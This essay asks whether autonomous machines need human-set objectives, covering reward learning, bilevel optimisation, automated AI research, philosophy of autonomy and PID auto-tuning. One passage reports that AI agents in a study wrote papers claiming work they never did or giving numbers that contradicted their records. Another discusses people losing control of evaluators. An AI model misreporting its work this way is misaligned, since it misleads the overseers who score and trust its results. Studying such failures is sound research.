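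Even when a program infers an objective from a driver's behaviour, the data comes from a human, and someone has to assume that the driver was doing what she wanted. If she drove slowly because she was tired or the motor was weak, the program may have inferred an objective she doesn't hold. Watching her for longer won't necessarily correct this because, as *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) points out, countless reward functions can yield the same optimal behaviour. To choose among them, the program needs further assumptions about which rewards are plausible and what mistakes people make.

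Someone must also decide whose behaviour the system should learn from. A cautious driver and a hurried one reveal different weights, and averaging them is also a choice. Asking people to judge behaviour instead of demonstrating it has a similar problem. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated clips of simulated robots. Their scores correlated at 0.83 on whether a robot had done its task, but only at 0.54 on whether it had done it as they expected. Two raters are too few to measure how much people disagree in general, but a program trained on one rater's scores would have learned a somewhat different standard of good behaviour from one trained on the other's.

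The objection does rule out the narrower claim that an engineer must specify the goal, because people can be the source of an objective that nobody has written down and that they couldn't state if asked. But the objective still comes from people.

### Goals that nobody chose

Animals are a harder case because they have goals but nobody designed them. Antsaklis intends his definition to cover natural systems, such as a bacterium that can reach a light by itself if nothing unexpected blocks its path. Singh and colleagues describe an animal's basic rewards as hard-wired by evolution because they were relevant to reproductive success.

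The regress can end in a process that has no preferences, such as evolution. A defender of the human source could call evolution the designer and reproductive success its objective, the F in the formula, but nobody chose that objective over the alternatives. Animals that left more offspring became more common, and their descendants inherited whatever drives had helped. Evolution doesn't aim at a final set of drives either. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) observes that animals' internal reward functions keep evolving, with no clear fixed point.

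Hume traced people's feelings to the "internal frame and constitution of animals", and that in turn to God. Many readers today would name evolution and upbringing instead, but on either account people didn't choose their most basic ends. If a person's chain of reasons can end in something nobody chose, the regress doesn't show that a machine's chain must pass through a person. The mathematics doesn't require it either. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), a paper on when rewards can express goals, covers both the case where the agent itself holds the preferences and the case where a separate designer does.

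A machine could have a goal that no person picked. For example, a program could draw its objective by lot. It would have no grounds for ranking that objective above the others, but it could pursue it just as well. Or someone might release programs that copy themselves with small variations. The ones that copied themselves most would become the most common, and after enough generations they might behave as if copying were their goal, even if the person who released them had only been curious about what would happen. In both cases a person built the system without choosing its goal. So although the regress shows that an optimiser can't justify its first objective by optimising, that objective needn't come from a person.

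Therefore, only the weaker version of the view holds as a matter of logic. An optimiser needs some standard from outside its own ranking of options, but that standard may come from a person, natural selection or chance.

The stronger version, that the source must be human, holds for nearly all the machines people build, but the reason is practical. People build machines to get something done. *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025) proposes a scale whose top level is a spacecraft that develops its own mission parameters and plans, while people on the ground check on it only occasionally. Even that spacecraft would work out what to do next in the service of a mission that somebody wanted. This fits what people usually mean by an autonomous machine, which Baker and Phillips, in their paper with Wojcik, describe as one that works with little or no human intervention but "for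 the purpose of doing some work for humans". The human share of the objective could become very small, perhaps a sentence at the start of a long mission, if machines learn to fill in the rest reliably.

Many people also believe that objectives *ought* to come from humans, particularly when a machine's choices put people at risk. The pedestrians in the delivery robot's path have a good claim to a say in how it trades their safety against speed. That claim rests on their interests, so it would be just as strong if machines could acquire goals in some other way. A machine whose objectives come from outside may still be autonomous, since people's own basic ends came from outside them too.

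## The view that each remaining human task can be automated

The human work behind an autonomous system can look like a list of jobs, such as picking the gains, setting the learning rate, collecting the data and writing the reward function. Many engineers and AI researchers expect machines to take over these jobs one at a time. Their general argument is that if a person chooses a setting by trying values and keeping what works, a program can do the same.

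### Turning a choice into a search

The argument divides learning into two levels. On the inner level, a program fits its parameters, w, to training data, using settings, λ, that come from outside. On the outer level, a second program tries different settings and keeps the ones whose results score best:

inner level: w*(λ) = argmin over w of L(w, λ)

outer level: λ* = argmin over λ of V(w*(λ))

L is the training loss, the error on the data the program learns from, and V is the validation loss, the error on data it hasn't seen. Mathematicians call this bilevel optimisation. A program runs the slow loop of design in place of the engineer.

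Suppose a company wants to predict how many minutes its delivery robot takes per kilometre. The training data are two trips, one of 1 km that took 5 minutes and one of 2 km that took 10. The program starts with w = 0 and repeatedly moves w in the direction that reduces its squared error. The learning rate, η, sets how far it moves each time:

w ← w − η × 5(w − 5)

The 5 inside the brackets is the right answer, five minutes per kilometre, and the 5 outside is the sum of the squared trip lengths (1² + 2²). The outer program trains the inner one for ten steps with each of three learning rates, then tests the results on a new 4 km trip that took 20 minutes.

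| Learning rate | w after ten steps | Prediction for 4 km | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.01 | 8.0 min | 12.0 min |
| 0.1 | 4.995 | 19.98 min | 0.02 min |
| 0.5 | −283 | −1,133 min | 1,153 min |

At 0.01, the steps are too short for w to reach the answer in time. At 0.5, each step overshoots by more than the one before, so w goes to 12.5, then −6.25, then 21.9. The outer program keeps 0.1, as an engineer looking at the same table would. If it searched further, it could find 0.2, which reaches the answer in a single step.

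The outer search has its own settings, such as the three candidates and the limit of ten steps, but a third program could choose those by comparing several outer searches. λ can also be a type of controller, a batch of data or, as in Singh, Lewis and Barto's search, a reward function.

### From self-tuning regulators to AI agents

Control engineers automated some of this work half a century ago. In *On Self Tuning Regulators* (1973), Karl Johan Åström and Björn Wittenmark analysed a controller that estimates a model of its plant from measurements and keeps recalculating its control law from that model. Engineers no longer had to work out the gains, but they still chose the form of the model and decided what counted as good control.

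Machine-learning researchers later automated the choice of hyperparameters, and then of whole learning methods, in a field called automated machine learning. Its standard book, *Automated Machine Learning* (2019), edited by Frank Hutter, Lars Kotthoff and Joaquin Vanschoren, describes a system that determines which approach performs best, so the user only has to provide data.

AI agents can search over choices that are hard to write down as numbers. *AI Control Scientist* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with a written request for a controller, which may be as vague as "avoid overshoot". One agent turns the request into mathematical limits, and a second chooses a kind of controller and writes the code. A third agent handles the tuning by writing a reward function and a range to search, then revising the reward based on the results. A conventional optimiser finds the best gains, because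 language models are unreliable at arithmetic. The user supplies the request, though the agents also consult stored knowledge about control and tuning.

*TrainExplorer* (2026) applies a similar method to training language models. Its agents choose data and training methods using a library of more than 300 research papers, then change one component at a time to isolate each change's effect.

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton extend the idea to goals in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience instead of from human data, and to take their rewards from things they can measure in the world. If a user asked for help getting fitter, a learned reward function might turn the request into a target based on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's feedback would then correct the function if it rewarded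 the wrong behaviour. Silver and Sutton describe this as bilevel optimisation, with the user's feedback at the upper level and the measurable signals at the lower one.

### Moderate and strong versions

All these systems leave something for people to decide. *TrainExplorer* takes as given a base model, a task, a budget and "a fixed evaluator", and defines the problem as

s* = argmax over s of E(θₛ)

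Here s is a training recipe, θₛ is the model it produces, and E is that model's score. The agents can change almost anything about s but nothing about E.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists other systems with the same structure. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a collection of coding agents that rewrite their own code, and it keeps agents according to their scores on two coding benchmarks. In AIDE2, an outer loop improves the tools of an inner loop, but it too keeps the changes that score better on benchmarks.

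A moderate version of the view is that people can hand over everything except the outermost evaluator, the measure used to judge which results of the last search are better. A strong version is that they can hand over the evaluator too.

The two-level argument supports only the moderate version. Suppose the delivery company let the outer program choose the test as well as the learning rate. The program could test on a trip of zero kilometres, for which every value of w correctly predicts zero minutes. All three learning rates would then get a perfect score, including the one that produced minus 283 minutes per kilometre. Another level of search could look for better tests, but it would need an objective too, so the regress would continue.

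The strong version therefore needs an evaluator that doesn't come from people. Natural selection or chance could supply one, but then nothing would ensure that the machine did anything people wanted.

Automating a task also requires people to hand it over. *What Will Remain for People to Do* argues that even if AI did all economically useful tasks more productively than humans, there would be "moral limits", because people believe that some tasks require a human in the loop to exercise moral judgment. That belief could change, but better optimisation alone wouldn't change it.

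### The forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated when AI could take over much of the remaining human work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In November 2026, they all forecast that this would likely happen in 2027, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

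Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. One of their methods treats research much like a list of jobs. It extrapolates Anthropic's graph of the share of research and development tasks at each level of automation, and gives a date of late 2027. Their other simple models give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

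The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks because METR's estimate and the automation graph both concern one company. Under the forecasters' previous model, which was less than three months old, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was below 4% even for the most aggressive forecaster. They conclude that the model was wrong but haven't settled on why. They also say they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

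Even if the forecast is right, it doesn't establish the strong version. The definition is about what a company would prefer, so it assumes a company still wants something from the research. Lifland and colleagues don't want people to hand over the job of deciding what that is. They call for a pause because they think companies are not on track to align such a system, that is, to make it pursue what its developers intend. Their worry suggests that the strong version could also come true unintentionally. If AI systems do all the research, they will probably also build the tests for their successors, and people could lose control of the evaluator without deciding to give it up.

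### Work that is hard to score

Choosing a learning rate is easy to automate because a program can check the result instantly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks like this one and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but think most tests of that automation measure only the verifiable part.

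In a conference keynote published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan argues that a company might say its AI had built its own successor when a language model had only suggested many changes and a program had kept the ones that worked. He calls that "just glorified hyperparameter search" and says it is very different from replacing the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people around the world whose ideas go into improving AI.

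Kirgis and colleagues, who include all three critics, tested agents on the open-ended part. They gave each of two agents the research question from an unpublished AI paper, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The papers' original authors then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with ideas close to the authors' own but dropped them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent.

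Narayanan says evaluation is very resistant to automation, but this experiment only partly supports him. The agents had AI reviewers, which never accepted the papers in dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later. The automated criticism was fairly good in this case, but the agents found no better response than adding caveats to their findings.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found a similar weakness on a task with a clear numerical target. They asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently discovered and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. The two-level argument assumes that the outer program has good candidates to choose from. Candidate learning rates are easy to supply because they are numbers, but nobody can supply a technique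 that hasn't been discovered, and a search can only select from the candidates it tries.

Agents can also mislead whoever scores their work. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at US national laboratories proposed follow-ups to their own work and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. Of these papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. An evaluator that read only the papers could have rewarded some of these false claims.

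Supporters of automation can reply that these results describe the models of 2026, not a permanent limit. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, that they are known for taking a side in this debate, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models. A mark out of six is also a score that a search could in principle maximise, but such scores are noisy, and slow and expensive to obtain. When the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

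The jobs that remain may matter more than their number suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how fast the whole can go. If machines do half the work a hundred times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the whole goes slightly less than twice as fast. OpenAI's own figures show that the handover is uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. OpenAI says humans are "still central".

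### Specifying and supervising

Narayanan and Kapoor had already predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's jobs. In later slides, Narayanan predicts that most future tasks will be "about specification & AI control".

They accept much of the case for automation. Their essay describes a "ladder of generality", on which each step reduces the programmer's work for a new task. The game-playing program AlphaZero, for example, needed little more than a description of chess and enough computing power to become better than any human within hours.

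But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the ladder works less well where mistakes have serious consequences. Self-driving cars also improved through a loop, in which better technology allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. That loop took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the last. An outer search needs many trials, and trials that put people at risk can't be rushed. They therefore expect automation to take a gradually larger part in AI development, with no single moment when machines take over.

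Narayanan also opposes automating peer review because researchers would then "give up control over the direction of progress to AI systems themselves". This objection would apply however good AI reviewers became, because it is about who decides what good research is.

In practice, this position is close to the moderate version because both leave people to say what counts as a good result. They differ over how much work that is. In the delivery example, it took one test trip, but a real company would also have to decide which streets to test on and whether arriving late is worse than arriving early. It would probably have to revise those decisions after seeing what the robot did.

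## The view that a machine with given goals can still be autonomous

If people decide what counts as a good result, it may seem obvious that the machine working towards it isn't fully autonomous. But the inference depends on a premise that usually goes unstated:

1. People gave the machine its goals.
2. Nothing that gets its goals from outside is autonomous.
3. Therefore, the machine isn't autonomous.

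The first statement is true of nearly every machine in use. The second is a claim about what autonomy is, which engineering can't settle. Philosophers test it mainly by asking whether people would count as autonomous by that standard.

### Autonomy as generating one's own goals

Some computer scientists define autonomy by where an agent's goals come from. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, describe three classes, each contained in the one before:

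- An object has a set of actions it is capable of and a set of attributes, such as being blue or upright.
- An agent is an object with at least one goal.
- An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation.

A goal is a state of affairs to bring about, and an agent's goal can belong to someone else. A coffee cup is an agent while it holds somebody's coffee, because it serves that person's purpose. Once nobody is using it, it is only an object again. A waiter who sees a half-full cup therefore has to work out whether someone is still using it before he clears it away.

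If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end. Luck and d'Inverno end it with motivations, which are desires or preferences that produce goals and don't derive from anything further. Greed, for example, is a motivation that might produce the goal of robbing a bank. They define an autonomous agent as one with motivations, so a programmer is autonomous, but an ordinary program is only an agent because the programmer supplies its goals. In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe treat autonomy as all-or-nothing and independence as a matter of degree. They accept independence as a practical approximation of autonomy, but maintain that an agent that needs help with a particular goal is still autonomous.

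Luck and d'Inverno's example of an autonomous machine undermines this apparent support for the second premise. A robot on a car production line has three motivations: achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally fits tyres, but it generates the goal of recharging when its power runs low and the goal of pausing when it is about to overheat. They call it autonomous because nobody imposed these goals on it. But somebody defined "achievement" as fitting tyres. Their definition of autonomy has no condition on where motivations come from, and the later paper treats them as innate. A machine can therefore meet the definition even if people chose all its top-level motivations.

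The definition may also be too easy to satisfy. Motivations are not supposed to be describable states of the environment, yet the robot's hunger amounts to keeping its power at a certain level. If that counts as a motivation, so does the rule that sends a robot vacuum cleaner back to its dock.

Defending the second premise requires a stricter condition that also applies to top-level goals. Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes software that monitors a user's mental health. The software may learn to recognise warning signs that nobody listed and decide to suggest a helpline, but this is a sub-goal of the designers' goal that people in distress seek help. Popa thinks the same would be true of artificial organisms that reproduced, because the purposes of the research project would explain why they had offspring. Animals' goals, by contrast,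 come from nature and nurture. Popa still allows that AI systems can be autonomous in the sense of identifying and pursuing goals, and denies only that they can be morally responsible.

### Owning a goal without choosing it

The philosopher Pim Haselager pointed out in 2005 that roboticists and philosophers used "autonomy" to mean different things. According to Institutional Robotics' *Autonomy* (2007), a blog post that summarises his paper, roboticists mean that a machine can handle unpredictable events without going back to its designer or operator. Many philosophers would say such a robot isn't truly autonomous, because its programmers are the only source of its goals.

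Haselager proposed a third sense, in which an agent can own a goal without having chosen it, as long as the goal matters to the agent's own success or failure. He connected this with homeostasis, a body's continual effort to keep itself stable. A robot that regulates its energy has a goal of its own, although it isn't free to ignore that goal. By this test, the robot on the production line would own the goal of recharging but not the goal of fitting tyres, which matters only to the factory.

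This explains why an animal's hunger seems to be its own even though the animal never chose it. But homeostasis can't be the whole test for people, because someone who risks her life for a cause is acting against her body's stability, and the cause is still hers. Haselager's test is less useful than his distinction between who chose a goal and whose goal it is. These are separate questions, so the fact that programmers chose a machine's goals doesn't by itself show that the goals aren't the machine's.

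### People's starting goals

People's most basic goals come from evolution and upbringing, so if getting goals from outside rules out autonomy, no person is autonomous. Some philosophers accept that conclusion. Anyone who rejects it has to revise the premise that outside goals rule out autonomy, usually by making autonomy depend on what an agent can do with the goals it was given.

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä quote the philosopher Gerald Dworkin's 1988 definition of autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences and desires, and either identify with them or change them in light of higher-order values. They also tell a story that fits this definition, about a boy who takes his beliefs and values from his tyrannical father, a soldier, and grows up to be a mercenary. After a few years of killing he becomes uneasy, reconsiders his aims and ends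 up a peace activist. They ask whether anyone could even imagine the same story about a robot, for example one that worked in a factory, got bored and took up maths.

### Could a machine change its final goal?

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that a machine could in principle be fully autonomous, by which he means able to decide its own ultimate goal. Immanuel Kant called this capacity giving oneself the law. A driverless car lacks it because its makers fixed its purpose, and the car only works out how to drive. Totschnig doesn't say that anyone could build a fully autonomous machine now.

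His main opponents are writers on the risks of AI, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They hold that a rational agent would never change its final goal, for reasons that Totschnig calls the finality argument:

1. A rational agent judges every action by how well it serves its present final goal.
2. Giving up that goal makes it less likely that the goal will come about.
3. Therefore, a rational agent won't choose to give it up.

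Bostrom's well-known example is an AI whose final goal is to make paper clips, and which eventually turns the whole universe into them. If this AI considered switching to staples, it would score the switch by the number of paper clips it would produce, so the score would be very low.

One objection is that people change their ultimate goals, as the mercenary did. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's side can reply that people never had a truly final goal, because evolution left them with a jumble of instincts and social influences, while engineers can give a machine a clear one. To the further objection that reconsidering one's goals is a sign of intelligence, they can reply that this may be true only of human intelligence. Totschnig considers both replies plausible and bases his case instead on the claim that an agent's goals depend on how it understands the world.

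The meaning of an AI's goals depends on its understanding of the world. Suppose an AI with the goal of making paper clips has used up all the paper and all the people as raw material. It then has to decide whether a bent piece of wire that nobody can use is still a paper clip. More precise wording wouldn't prevent such problems, because technical terms rest on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. A modern engineer whose instructions mentioned "phlogiston", a substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things, would have to guess what the writer would have wanted. Totschnig notes that Bostrom foresaw that an AI might discover that its ways of thinking about values were based on confusions.

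This shows that designers may not get what they had in mind, but it doesn't show that the machine has chosen a goal. If a robot told to photograph every fish in an aquarium learns that dolphins are mammals and stops photographing them, it has only understood its instructions better. Totschnig replies that nobody can predict how a very intelligent machine would reinterpret its goal, so for practical purposes the machine determines the goal itself. But being unpredictable doesn't make a machine self-governing, since dice are unpredictable too.

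Totschnig's second argument is that a machine with a general understanding of the world would adopt only goals that it found valid, because it would know that a goal is pointless without some value behind it. He thinks this would happen whether values come from the objective world, from reason, from evolution or from an agent's own will.

This argument, which Totschnig calls incontrovertible, has a gap, because an agent may know that a goal has no justification and still keep it. A football fan may agree that it doesn't matter which team wins and still care very much. If Hume was right that reason can't supply ends, a machine could understand everything about values and go on making paper clips. The argument is weakest if values come from an agent's own will, because a machine whose will is set on making paper clips might then have as much justification for its goal as any agent can have.

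In 2020, Totschnig could say that existing machines kept their goals because each had information about only one domain, such as road traffic. AI agents now work in many domains and can discuss whether a goal is worth pursuing. That removes one obstacle he named, but an agent may be able to discuss whether a goal is justified without the answer affecting what it pursues.

The computer scientist Louise Dennis disagrees with both sides in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020). She points out that the finality argument assumes a perfect reasoner. No agent has a perfect model of the world, so even one that would never knowingly change its goal might do so by mistake. Real systems also take shortcuts, such as accepting an action that is good enough or preferring a safe option to a risky one with a higher expected score, and they might deliberately alter their goals as part of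 this process. However, an accidental change wouldn't make a machine more autonomous, just as a head injury that changed someone's values wouldn't make that person more autonomous.

Dennis also doubts that an agent has to be able to change its final goal to be autonomous. She imagines a machine that makes paper clips because they serve humanity and switches to something else when the world has enough of them. Its final goal of serving humanity never changes, but it adopts and drops all its other goals. Dennis expects that many lay people would call the machine fully autonomous, and thinks it isn't clear that they would be wrong. People are in a similar position if some of their deepest ends, such as avoiding pain, never change.

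The opponents' remark about human messiness may help here. When people revise a goal, they usually judge it by something else they care about, as the mercenary presumably did when he became uneasy. They can do this because they have many goals in no perfect order. A machine with one exact goal has nothing to judge it by, but a machine that has learned many different aims from its training data might, even though they all came from people.

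### Mele's zygote argument

It might still make a difference that somebody designed the machine for a purpose. Parents shape their children, but they don't usually create them to do a particular thing. The philosopher Alfred Mele invented a case in which someone does create a human being for such a purpose.

A goddess, Diana, wants an event to happen in 30 years. Her universe is deterministic, meaning that its state at one time and the laws of nature fix everything that happens later. She knows both, so she can work out which arrangement of atoms will lead to the event. She assembles a zygote, a fertilised egg, in a woman called Mary, and it grows into a man called Ernie. Thirty years later, Ernie deliberates, decides that a certain action is best and does it, which brings about the event.

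In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, Fischer quotes Mele's description of the adult Ernie as mentally healthy, "ideally self-controlled" and a reliable deliberator. Nobody has coerced him. He may have values he couldn't get rid of, but they play no part in motivating this action.

The argument then goes:

1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie isn't free and isn't morally responsible for anything he does.
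2. As far as freedom and responsibility go, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came about and the way an ordinary zygote comes about in a deterministic universe.
3. Therefore, in a deterministic universe nobody is free or morally responsible.

The zygote argument is an argument against compatibilists, who believe that people can be free even if the universe is deterministic. Compatibilists can resist it by rejecting either premise. Some say that Ernie is free, since he reasons and controls himself as well as anyone. Others agree that he isn't free, but say that Diana's plan makes him different from ordinary people. *Aborting the zygote argument* (2012) examines four ways of reading the argument and concludes that it is no threat to compatibilism.

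What the argument implies for machines depends on which premise, if either, one rejects. Someone who accepts both has to say that people are no freer than Ernie, at least if the universe is deterministic, so being designed is no special problem for machines. If Ernie is free, design alone doesn't take away anyone's freedom. Only someone who thinks ordinary people are free but Ernie is not can say that being designed for a purpose is worse for freedom than being raised.

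That position is hard to defend. Suppose Diana had mixed atoms with no plan and happened to produce the same zygote. Ernie would have had the same thoughts and made the same decision for the same reasons. The only difference would be what Diana had in mind before he was born, and it is hard to see how that could affect whether he governs himself. Her plan gives people someone else to blame, which may be part of why Ernie seems less responsible. The intuition that he isn't free also may not be widespread. Cova, in *It was all a cruel angel’s thesis from the start*, concludes that ordinary people's reactions to such cases don't support the argument.

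Mickelson (2020), in *The Zygote Argument Is Still Invalid*, defends the objection that the argument's premises establish at most a correlation between determinism and a lack of freedom, not that determinism is the cause. Mickelson's alternative explanation is that Ernie lacks free will because he didn't create himself in the way freedom requires. Mele weakened his conclusion after hearing these criticisms, according to *The Zygote Argument is invalid* (2015). If Mickelson's explanation is right, machines and people all lack free will for the same reason as Ernie.

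The comparison has limits. Mele's argument is about free will and moral responsibility, and one might think that Ernie governs himself but isn't to blame for what he does. Engineers usually have a purpose in mind, as Diana did, but unlike her they can't work out what their creation will do in 30 years if it is a learning system, just as parents can't with a child.

### History and structure

Philosophers who discuss such cases differ on whether autonomy depends on an agent's past. In a structural theory, only the agent's present organisation counts. Dworkin's definition, at least as quoted, is structural because it requires a capacity to reflect on one's desires and doesn't mention how one got that capacity. In a historical theory, how the agent came to have its values also matters.

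Mele supports the historical side with another story. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought about for years. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers, who remove Beth's values and give her Ann's. Beth now works like Ann and fully approves of her life when she reflects on it. According to a purely structural theory, Beth is as autonomous as Ann. Mele thinks she isn't, and most readers will probably agree.

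Hakli and Mäkelä use Mele's theory to argue that robots can't be autonomous in the way that responsibility requires. They grant that engineers might give a robot consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. But to do or learn anything, the robot needs some initial objective, such as a reward function to maximise. Its designers supply that objective, and the robot can't get rid of it. In Mele's terms the objective is compelled, so neither it nor the actions it leads to are authentically the robot's own.

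They know the standard reply, that genes and upbringing program people too, and answer that what matters is the kind of process that shaped the agent. Engineering, they say, is closer to what happened to Beth. But they also say that the source of the compulsion needn't be an agent. That makes their answer less convincing, because evolution then seems to compel people to dislike pain in much the same way. People didn't arrange to have this dislike and can't shed it at will, and it motivates a lot of what they do.

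The argument also fits some machines better than others. A robot that keeps learning after deployment may maximise the same reward function for as long as it operates. In many other systems, engineers use the reward function during training and then remove it, so the finished system has only the habits that training produced. Whether it could shed those habits depends on the system. If it could, and the habits did not compel its actions, it would be more like Ernie than Beth, and only the zygote argument would count against its autonomy.

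Historical theories also differ on what kind of past an agent needs. Some set a negative condition, which rules out events such as brainwashing, while others set a positive condition, which requires that something did happen, such as the agent trying out its values and making them its own. *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), a review of a later book by Mele, agrees with him that responsibility depends on history but favors a positive condition. It also argues that compatibilists can answer the zygote argument.

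Under a negative condition, a machine's autonomy depends on whether training counts as manipulation. A company that retrains a system to replace its existing preferences does something rather like what the dean did to Beth. Initial training is different because there are no earlier values to override, but Mele extends his idea of compulsion to agents created with values they can't shed. Under a positive condition, a newly trained machine would probably fail, but it might come to qualify by acting on its values, seeing the results and revising some of them, which is roughly how children seem to become autonomous.

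A machine can more easily count as autonomous under a structural theory. A thermostat still fails, since it can't reflect on its set point. A trained system would qualify if it could examine its goals and change them for reasons it recognised, regardless of who supplied the goals. This reflection would have to affect its later behaviour, so producing a convincing text about its goals would not be enough.

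On none of these theories does it follow from "people gave it its goals" alone that a machine isn't autonomous. The inference does work for some senses of "fully autonomous":

| Sense of "fully autonomous" | Do human-set objectives defeat the claim? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No run-time help | No | A car that needs no help on the road satisfies this sense, even though people decided where it should go and how safely it should drive. |
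| No human design choices | Yes | Choosing the objective is a design choice. A machine that drew its objective by lot would avoid this one, but people would still have made others. |
| Self-chosen goals | It depends on what choosing requires | If an agent must be the original source of its goals, yes, but people fail this test too. If it only has to be able to examine and revise them, objectives that people set at the start don't defeat the claim, though objectives it can never revise might. |

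## Does tuning still need people?

Even a machine that picked its objective at random would have settings that someone or something had to choose. Engineers have been automating that choice for more than half a century, first in factories and aircraft and more recently with AI agents that run hundreds of experiments in a few days.

### What the three gains do

A PID controller adds up three responses to the error, each with its own gain. Suppose a room needs its heating valve 30% open to stay at the set point on a cold day, and the proportional gain is 10% per degree. With the proportional term alone, the valve is 30% open only when the room is three degrees too cold, so the temperature settles there. A higher gain shrinks the gap but makes the controller react more strongly to every change. Because the room warms up with a delay, the temperature starts to swing if the gain is too high.

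The integral term closes the gap because it keeps growing while any error remains. Åström and Hägglund (2020) prove this in *PID Control*, a set of lecture slides from Lund University. If the error settled at a nonzero constant, its integral would keep growing, so the command to the valve would never settle. The drawback of a high integral gain is overshoot, since whatever the integral built up while the room was cold takes time to run down.

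The derivative term extends the current trend in a straight line. If the room is two degrees too cold and warming by one degree a minute, a controller that looks half a minute ahead acts as if the error were 1.5 degrees and eases off early. This term is hard to set, and most engineers leave it out. Small random errors in the sensor look like sudden changes, and Åström and Hägglund show an example plant with a "derivative cliff", where a little too much derivative gain makes a stable loop unstable.

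### Tuning at the push of a button

In 1942 John Ziegler and Nathaniel Nichols published rules for choosing a controller's gains by experiment. In one of them, an engineer raises the proportional gain until the plant just keeps oscillating, then calculates the settings from that gain and the period of the oscillation. The engineer has to bring the plant to the edge of instability, where a slightly higher gain would make the oscillations grow.

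Åström and Hägglund (1984), in *Automatic Tuning of Simple Regulators with Specifications on Phase and Amplitude Margins*, described a simple way for a machine to estimate the same two numbers. The tuner temporarily replaces the PID controller with a relay, a switch with two positions. The relay pushes the command up by a fixed amount whenever the measurement is below the set point, and down by the same amount whenever it is above. Because the plant responds late, the measurement overshoots each time and soon settles into a steady oscillation, and the size of the push limits how large the swings are.

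Suppose the relay pushes by 1 unit, and the measurement swings 0.5 either side of the set point with a period of 10 seconds. The relay's output is a square wave, which consists of a sine wave of amplitude 4/π, or about 1.27, plus faster ripples that most plants smooth out. A sine wave of 1.27 goes into the plant and one of 0.5 comes out. A proportional controller that multiplied 0.5 back up to 1.27 would keep the oscillation going forever, and the gain that does this is called the ultimate gain. An online tutorial, *PID Tuning with Relay Feedback (Åström–Hägglund)*, derives the general formula, in which d is the relay's push and a is the amplitude of the oscillation:

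Kᵤ = 4d/(πa) = 4/(π × 0.5) ≈ 2.55

The Ziegler–Nichols rule then backs away from the edge:

- gain = 0.6 × 2.55 ≈ 1.53
- integral time = 10/2 = 5 seconds
- derivative time = 10/8 = 1.25 seconds

Dividing the gain by the integral time gives Kᵢ ≈ 0.31, and multiplying the gain by the derivative time gives K_d ≈ 1.91. The result is approximate because the formula ignores the ripples. Using a rig of coupled water tanks, Hornsey, at Teesside University, tried two ways of making the estimate more accurate and found clear benefits.

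*Auto-tuners for PID Controllers* (Åström and Hägglund, 2011) shows a recording from a distillation column whose temperature was oscillating under a badly tuned controller. An operator switched the controller to manual at 11:15, which stopped the oscillation, but the process drifted. At 14:00 somebody pressed the tuning button on a newly installed auto-tuner, and nobody touched it again. By 20:00 it had finished tuning and was controlling the temperature well, using a derivative term that extrapolated 1,100 seconds ahead.

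People still made several choices:

- the sensor, the valve and the use of a PID controller to connect them
- the temperature to hold
- the size of the relay's push, which has to stand out from the noise without spoiling the product
- the rule that turns the measurements into gains
- the moment to press the button, and whether to keep the result

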